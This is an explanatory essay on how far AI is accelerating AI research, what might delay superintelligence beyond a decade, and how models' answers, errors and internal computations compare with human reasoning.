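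Today's agents are far better than the tools in that experiment, so the slowdown it found is out of date, but its lesson about self-assessment still holds. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The follow-up probably understated the benefit of AI because many people refused to do any of their work without it, as Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Comparison groups get harder to recruit as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The team thought developers were probably getting more out of AI by early 2026 than a year before, but couldn't say how much more.

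OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, instead of asking them for a multiple. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, each person's work is worth about 1.67 times as much, which is far below 12. These answers are still opinions about a hypothetical trade, but the question makes people think about what they would lose.

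### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast research

Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time, and that choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results take the other half. If AI makes coding s times as fast, a project that used to take one unit of time now takes

1/(2s) + 1/2

If coding takes half of a project's time, making it eight times as fast cuts the project to 56% of its original length, so the researcher works 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding became instant, the researcher would work only twice as fast, because the other half of the project would take as long as before.

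The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, and they may not. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. A reader replying to Kwa points out that code output could at most have doubled if researchers originally spent half their time coding and research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions. So either people now use code that takes less effort to write for things they would once have skipped, like the experiments that the Anthropic researcher described, or much of the extra code is less valuable.

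Kwa (2026), who works at METR, found that every economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming that code written with agents is as good and as concise as earlier code. That assumption is doubtful, because code that takes almost no effort to write tends to be longer and to include more that nobody needs. Others at METR disagree with his modelling.

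Doubling researchers' output doesn't double the pace at which models improve, because progress also depends on chips and data, which AI doesn't add. Linch (2026) therefore argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if AI has doubled the pace, it must have made the research work far more than twice as fast. In Ho and Whitfill's intermediate case from the previous section, for example, labour has one third of the weight in research effort and computing power has the rest. If progress is proportional to effort, labour has to become eight times as productive to double the pace, because 8^(1/3) = 2.

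| Gain in researchers' productivity | Implied speed-up in progress |
|---|---|
| 1.67 (OpenAI researchers' headcount trade) | 1.19 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 12 (Anthropic's Slack polls) | 2.3 |

Each company's opinions are close to its own index, 1.17 for OpenAI and 1.9 for Anthropic. The match may be a coincidence, since the one-third weight is rough and the opinions are even less precise. But it means a 12-fold gain in personal productivity and a twofold gain in progress can happen together.

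### Can AI do the research itself?

So far, AI mostly assists researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

OpenAI's researchers describe similar limits. They still consider agents worse than themselves at choosing promising research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, iXBT reports. According to Infobae, some said agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", which people have to check closely before using it at a larger scale. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. One pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

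The researchers also credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

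OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the six months before the announcement, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and in October the agents finished only 35% of such tasks unaided.

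### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, its public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

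METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report "overall understates" how much the company's AI development is accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, after reading her METR colleagues' findings, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

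Anthropic said on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis, and the choice let the company accept the stricter safeguards without conceding that AI had already doubled its speed.

The public evidence was not enough to require that concession. METR measured an increase in benchmark scores, and OpenAI has counted what its agents do and how often they succeed. But the threshold depends on how fast either company would be moving without AI, which nobody has measured. METR inferred AI's share from interviews, ruling out other causes, and records that Anthropic has kept private. METR is even less certain about the coming year. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress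 within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the eleven weeks.

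## What could delay superintelligence beyond ten years?

Most of the things that could slow AI down would delay it by months, or a year or two. A much longer delay would probably come only from a lasting stagnation in investment, the need for an ability that current methods can't produce, or an international agreement that holds. The effect of a delay also depends on the original forecast. A three-year delay would leave Patel's forecast of 2030 well within the decade but push a forecast of 2035 past the end of it.

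### How long can computing power keep growing?

The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Much of that growth came from slack that the industry could use only once. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Vast amounts of digital text were also ready for training.

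The computation used to train leading language models can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. It has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the Epoch figures collected by Heffernan in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You calculates for Epoch AI that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies have made up part of the difference by training for longer, with runs lengthening about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a three-month run would last a year by 2030, and its methods would be out of date before it finished.

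Electricity is the most often mentioned shortage. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 gigawatts and expects another 120 by 2030, three quarters of it for AI. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The agency considers grids a significant bottleneck because transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as the data centres they serve. The Week's *Data centers* describes further delays from permits, local opposition and shortages of workers and gas turbines. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half the planned capacity may get built in the near term.

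The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual construction sites, is much more optimistic. It had forecast 43 gigawatts of new capacity for 2027, but the investor Brad Gerstner guessed 25. In reply to Gerstner, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Dylan Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, counted more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 of the several hundred sites they follow. They think the shortage could move from buildings to chips.

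Even if Goldman Sachs is right, the delay is modest. Suppose half of each year's planned capacity never gets built, but the amount built still grows 2.5-fold a year. The industry then reaches each level of computing power about nine months late, because that is how long computing power takes to double at that rate. A shortage adds years only if it also lowers the growth rate.

Investors could slow the growth of computing power by refusing to spend more each year. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Heffernan. If spending on chips stayed flat, the computing power that companies bought would grow by 49% a year instead of the current 150%. At 49%, a milestone that needed 54 times as much hardware would take ten years to reach instead of a little over four.

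### Do better algorithms make hardware less important?

Recent progress has depended less on hardware than outsiders assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of AI's recent gains in ability, although computing power may still be the most important resource for research. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that progress could speed up further without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

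Kaplan compared models' pretraining loss (the average penalty for predicting text badly, so lower is better) with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
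| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, mainly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but still scored below o1. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, but these gains didn't require a better pretrained model.

Finding better algorithms takes computing power as well as labour, because researchers have to run experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research labour doubles while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%, compared with 100% if both double. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power, and that accounting for this cuts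 AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half, whereas METR had guessed 80%.

Some new methods also work well only in large training runs, so a company whose hardware had stopped growing would benefit less from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. He expects the effect to be small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the measurements much.

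Shortages of power or chips seem likely to delay superintelligence by a year or two. Flat investment over many years could delay it by five years or more, especially if the software feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

### Which abilities may be missing?

Employees get better at a job by doing it, but a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed afterward. An agent that works out how a company handles its invoices therefore has to leave notes for itself and read them next time. Notes preserve facts well but are a poor substitute for practice. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work don't settle how much this matters, because each model had only one attempt and no chance to improve over a year in the job.

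Models also need far more examples than people do. Someone who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of 18, while leading models train on trillions. The difference matters little where examples are plentiful or a computer can generate them, but it matters more in work such as treating a rare disease or negotiating a merger, where even an expert sees few cases.

AI companies have partial answers to both problems. They release new models every few months, so lessons from recent work can go into the next round of training, and every copy of a model has what that training taught it. A hundred million words could be enough text for a model to learn from if someone finds a more efficient method, and automated researchers would be looking for one. A missing ability delays superintelligence for long only if AI research depends on it or if developing it requires slow physical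 experiments.

Judgement is harder to train because reinforcement learning needs a score. In 2025 the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that the method could produce expert performance with the right feedback loop, but that researchers had shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. AI has since moved from competition problems to famous open ones. Whether it will make similar progress in AI research depends partly on how closely that research resembles mathematics.

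### Is mathematics a preview of AI research?

Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026) that proving theorems is only one layer of mathematics. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and much of algebra after that, and AI is now taking over proof. Ord places asking good questions and founding new fields above proof, and he sees very little evidence that AI can do either.

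He first argues that there are too many possible mathematical questions to search one by one. The possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that worked through them in sequence, proving each true one in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. (That problem asks how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart, and AI disproved the leading conjecture about it in May.) Mathematicians somehow find the good questions without examining most of the bad ones. A yes-or-no question also contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer.

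New fields appear even more rarely. Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon of drawing in the sand, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Developers also have no good benchmark for asking questions, so they have no score to use in training the skill.

Patel replied in November that AI had by then solved a Millennium Prize problem without this skill. He thinks AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so working through random conjectures is of little use to them, whereas AI companies want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter. The field has also gone fifteen years without needing much new theory. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Douglas believes researchers could have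 invented it two years earlier, since many had already seen the value of attention, its main mechanism. On this view, a system that can draw on the whole literature and keep combining ideas would find many such improvements.

Patel is right that AI researchers usually start with a question. For years they have asked "Does this change give a better model for the same computation?", and a computer can score the answer. But while a computer can check a formal proof conclusively with little computing power, testing a training method uses a lot of this scarce resource, and a method that succeeds in a small run may fail in a large one. Someone therefore has to choose which experiments are worth running. Ord compares asking good questions in mathematics to finding hypotheses worth testing in science, so his argument covers more of AI research than Patel allows. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's researchers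 still thought they were better than their agents at choosing experiments.

Ord's argument from numbers is weaker than it seems, because the number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length, yet AI has learned to find good proofs without trying all the others. Questions differ from proofs mainly because they have no score. Developers might create one based on, say, how much later work builds on a result, though it would be slow and noisy. Ord accepts that AI may acquire these skills "very swiftly".

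Patel's argument therefore supports early automation of much AI research, but it doesn't show that the results will extend to work without clear scores. Ord's argument is more directly relevant to superintelligence. An AI that could prove anything but couldn't tell which theorems were worth proving would not surpass the best mathematicians at mathematics. AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem isn't evidence against his argument, because mathematicians had chosen the problem. Nobody has shown that good judgement needs a scientific breakthrough, but if it does, the breakthrough could take a decade or more, and we couldn't predict the delay from trend lines.

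### Does slow adoption mean slow progress?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a tool and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They call it a "normal technology", meaning one on the scale of electricity. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 keynote in which Narayanan restated their case.

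Narayanan separates four stages that move at different speeds. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products such as coding agents, early users learn what works, and finally whole industries reorganise. Factory owners went through the last stage with electricity. At first they replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. He thinks this last stage has barely begun for AI, even in software.

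Programming is his main evidence. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he divided mental work into three parts that each take about a third of the effort. These are deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI now writes most code, but the number of employed software engineers was still growing, because they used the time saved to do more deciding and delivering. Mounk objected that companies built around AI from the start might not need people in those roles.

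Superintelligence could still arrive by 2030 even if Narayanan is right about all of this. A working system inside one company would count, even if law firms were still learning to use models from 2026. His evidence about jobs and factories concerns the effects of AI and puts no limit on how capable the most advanced system can be.

Slow adoption could still hold back AI's abilities indirectly. If customers take decades to reorganise, AI companies may earn too little to keep buying more chips, and computing power would grow more slowly. AI may also need practice in hospitals, courts or factories, where mistakes are too harmful for anyone to let an untested system learn by trial and error. Both effects would be weaker in AI research, because AI companies are the first to use their own systems and can reorganise quickly, as OpenAI's rapid adoption of agents suggests.

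Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could stand far above humanity, and they count people's tools as part of human ability. The AI Futures Project's definition avoids assuming a single scale by comparing performance task by task. But some tasks leave little room to improve on the best people. No one can exceed the maximum score on a diagnosis test, and chance may similarly limit political forecasting. These limits are a good reason to doubt that AI could ever be "far better" at virtually everything, but they don't rule out AI that beats the best experts wherever improvement is possible.

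In July Narayanan qualified the framework, saying it holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously, though he says it doesn't worry him much. But most forecasts of early superintelligence depend on it, so the framework gives little reason to reject them. Four months later, METR found that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's progress.

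### How much time could a deliberate slowdown add?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but says companies should go slowly enough to handle the risks. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January while continuing smaller research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). After training a model that advances the state of the art, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future ones more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

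Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures model to estimate how much time the waiting periods would add. The figures are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland assumed that the waits would apply throughout the period of rapid self-improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
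|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week postponement of pretraining adds only two or three days in the model, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Outsiders can't verify the postponement because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Holding back a finished product, as Anthropic did with Mythos from February to June, does little to slow research if the company's own staff can keep using it.

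Limits on research itself would have more effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of a company that cuts the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. Greenblatt's formula implies that, if research labour stayed the same, software progress would slow to about 58% of its former pace, so three years of progress would take about five. Progress would slow further if the company also had fewer chips to run its AI researchers.

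OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected to relying on pretraining loss. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

Competition limits how long any one country can wait. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Chinese models have consistently been months behind. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Unless China also slows down, a cautious American policy might therefore delay superintelligence by only a year or so.

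Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, and that this would probably require an international agreement. He thinks the United States should halt AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Such an agreement could delay superintelligence by a decade or more if it lasted, but governments would have to be able to detect secret training.

Most proposals rely on monitoring large groups of chips, but Kaplan's figures suggest that smaller groups may be enough. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this very bad news for such agreements. A reader replied that Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models, and that the most capable ones may well have used more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish says Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers begin at a tenth of that amount. As algorithms improve, a secret project will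 need fewer chips to achieve the same ability, so the longer governments take to reach an agreement, the harder it will be to enforce.

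## Do today's AI systems reason as people do?

People expect to understand a tool well enough to know when it will fail. With an AI system, many rely on what they know of other people. If it solves a hard problem or explains its method well, they trust it with easier problems of the same kind. That is only safe if the system reasons as people do, and there are at least five things to compare. Take the sum 36 + 59. A person and a machine could be alike or different in

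- the answers they give, such as 95
- the errors they make, including which sums they get wrong
- the steps that lead to an answer
- the concepts they use, such as whether 36 counts as similar to 37 or to other numbers ending in 6
- the way they learned to add.

A pocket calculator gives the same answers as a careful accountant but has nothing else on this list in common with one.

### Matching people's answers

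The most ambitious attempt to reproduce human answers is a language model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, into plain text. In many of the experiments, people chose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on this text. They penalised it only for failing to predict what participants chose, so Centaur learned to give the human answer whether or not it was right.

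Centaur's average penalty (the same −log p that developers use in pretraining) was 0.44 on participants it had not seen, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, while the specialised models gave it about 57%. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training data, including one with a new cover story and one with an extra slot machine. In economic games, people find other people's moves easier to predict than an artificial player's. Centaur did too, predicting people's moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial player's with 35%.

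Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A program that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right on most turns, because people rarely switch, but it would never switch if it played by itself. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap and in some runs never changed machines. The original Llama was worse at predicting choices but adapted more normally.

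Binz and colleagues had run a similar test on another slot-machine game and found that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people. Namazova and colleagues looked at the same game turn by turn and found that their simulated players lacked the human habit the game was designed to detect, which is exploring more when more turns are left.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, whereas a person given that order would have pressed J. Centaur did best with the correct instructions, so it uses them, but it also relies heavily on patterns in the choices themselves.

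Most people can repeat a list of about seven digits, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) found that Centaur sometimes repeated 256 without a mistake. When asked to, it could also give accurate answers with a reaction time of one millisecond, which no human could do.

These results support the critics' main argument, that predicting behaviour doesn't show a shared mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that comparing outputs alone could make a system that thinks seem equivalent to one that doesn't. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". He also notes that Binz's team had toned down an earlier claim to have built the first unified model of human cognition. The published claim, that Centaur predicts human choices unusually well, holds up in experiments like those it was trained on, but in other experiments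 its answers can quickly stop looking human.

### Errors that people wouldn't make

Language models are first trained to predict text. From this, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that they would make fewer mistakes when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on a mechanical task with only one right answer. Experiments on the models of the time confirmed this.

OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to get extensive training in step-by-step reasoning, still made such errors, though fewer of them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked it to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 92% right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 47% when it was a very unlikely one. A person might make similar mistakes by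 guessing ahead, but not by working through the letters one at a time.

On the harder messages, o1 also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12, though the two are about equally hard with pencil and paper. On simpler tasks, o1 scored equally well on common and uncommon versions but wrote more working for the uncommon ones. It wrote far more, for example, when it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first, though it was still right 99.9% of the time.

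Tests from 2026 find that rarity still matters, though unevenly:

- *Programming.* *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 problems in obscure programming languages, with documentation. In the better-known ones, it mostly wrote valid programs, and its errors were mainly in the logic. In rarer ones, it often broke the language's basic rules. It solved nothing in Whitespace, a language made up of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
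- *Grammar.* *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaced common words in test sentences with rare ones. When researchers asked six models whether sentences were grammatical, accuracy on one kind of passive sentence fell from 91% to 76%. On some other constructions, a test based on the probabilities that models gave to the sentences found almost no change.

Familiarity helps people too, and a programmer new to Whitespace would also struggle. Counting errors differ more clearly from human ones. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a leading model counted lists of up to 317 items with only a few mistakes, then began to fail over a narrow range of lengths. Another could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A person might lose count anywhere in a long list, but the punctuation would hardly matter, and with a tally they could keep counting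 indefinitely. Extra reasoning gave the models no such benefit. Across 77 models that can work with or without it, turning it on multiplied token use by a median of 224, and the median improvement was zero.

Newer models make fewer of these errors, and many can avoid them by writing and running a short program. But the remaining errors are still hard to predict from experience with people. A person who can design an operating system can also count past 317, and would probably remember to allow for a school pickup, which most agents in ShellBench forgot.

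### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model's answers and errors can often be explained in several ways, so researchers also look inside the models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million simpler components, called features. Many features are active only when the text involves something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced which features influenced an answer, then strengthened or weakened those features in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

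When Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the answer to 36 + 59 without writing out any working, two calculations happen in parallel:

1. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.
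3. Later features combine the two results. Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The method never carries a 1. The estimate can be wrong by up to four in either direction, because the last digit corrects it.

When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. They traced the answer again in this longer exchange and found the same features active as before, so the model had not changed methods. Its explanation resembled the explanations of addition in its training text.

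People would recognize each part of the calculation, because they estimate and know that 6 and 9 make 15. They also give confident but mistaken accounts of their own thinking. But few people would add by roughly estimating the sum and looking up the last digit at the same time, and someone who described carrying the 1 would probably have done it.

The same feature for 6 + 9 also appeared in unexpected places, such as an academic citation in which the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of a journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

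### Numbers as positions on circles

The features describe what Claude computes but not how a network can represent a number in a form that it can add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found an answer in three other models. Each represents a number a roughly as

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with a separate cosine and sine for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term places the number on a line. Each cosine and sine together place it on a circle, like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T numbers.

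Adding numbers then means adding angles. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees, the same position as 6, and 59 is at 324 degrees, the same position as 9. Adding 36 and 59 gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. A full turn doesn't change the position, so the result is at 180 degrees, the position of 5, and the circle gives the last digit without any carrying. The line and the largest circle indicate the size of the sum. This description differs from the one for Claude and concerns different models, but both divide the work in much the same way.

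Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea by deleting the line and circles from one model's internal activity. This hurt the model's addition about as much as deleting everything it had stored about the number. For some other tasks, including integer division, the line and circles explained less than a standard statistical summary of the same size, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

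Models also use this machinery where people would not. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which month comes six months after August. A person might count through the months or picture them in a circle. Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers confirmed this by copying the internal result into an ordinary addition problem, where the model tended to output 14. Llama also represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't use the circle for this calculation.

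The detour also causes some odd mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", it had often computed the correct sum, 30, but failed to convert it to a month. A person who had reached 30 would usually convert it correctly.

### Steps that look more human

Other calculations inside models follow an order that a person would recognise. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. It also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so it partly recalled an association and partly worked out the answer.

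The model can also plan ahead, although it was trained to predict one token at a time. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line, then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". In tests on 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for a different final word, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

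Whether the model's steps resemble a person's therefore depends on the task. It finds a state capital or a rhyme through stages like those a person might describe, but it adds numbers in a different way that its own explanation doesn't reveal.

### Do models share our concepts?

A model stores each word or image as a long list of numbers, called a representation. If two lists are similar, the model usually treats the things they represent as similar. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on one statistical picture of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If human brains have arrived at the same picture, capable AI should come to share our concepts.

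Later tests support a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures give larger models higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Larger models tend to represent each input as a longer list of numbers, which produces more similarity by chance. Models with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data, so that one model's representation of a dog might be paired with another's of a teapot, and measured how much similarity remained by chance.

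After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still agreed about neighbours. If wolves and foxes are among the closest things to dogs in one model, they tend to be in another too, although the distances differ. Neighbours are a safer measure because chance agreement is low and doesn't depend on the length of the lists. With 1,000 items, two unrelated models would share on average only about 1% (10/999) of each item's ten nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of convergence disagree partly because they use different criteria for when two representations match.

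Models that represent a question similarly may still answer it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between the models' representations averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. They conclude that models share ways of reading a problem more than ways of solving it. However, Gröger and colleagues criticise this measure, among others, and it gave untrained models with random settings a higher similarity (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The 0.875 average is therefore weak evidence that the models had learned the same concepts.

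Comparisons with the brain have a similar problem. Researchers typically record people's brain activity while they listen to or read a text, then feed the same text to a model. They test whether a simple formula can predict the brain activity from the model's representations. It can, to some extent, and Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* that the predictions are more accurate with larger models. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) reports that a model's early layers best match earlier activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, and its later layers match later activity. This suggests that the brain and the model process language in a similar order.

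*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), a study of three languages, casts doubt on that interpretation. It found a match between models and many brain regions in every language. But the pattern across the models' layers didn't follow how surprising each word was, which it should have done if the match came from brains and models both predicting the next word. The study attributes the match to both keeping track of what words mean, whatever they then do with that information. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, warn that some reported matches may not be real.

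The evidence for shared concepts is better within a single model. Asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Claude 3.5 Haiku used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, then put the answer into the language of the question at the end. Those features correspond to ideas that people have too. Models and people probably agree on much of what is similar to what, but they could still use that knowledge in very different ways.

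### Learning from text and learning from teachers

People and models differ most clearly in how they learn. As the previous section described, models need far more text than a child hears, and their weights normally stay fixed after training. Models also learn methods and explanations separately, whereas a teacher shows a child how to carry the 1 and explains it at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through whatever adjustments make its answers more accurate. Its explanation therefore need not match the method it uses.

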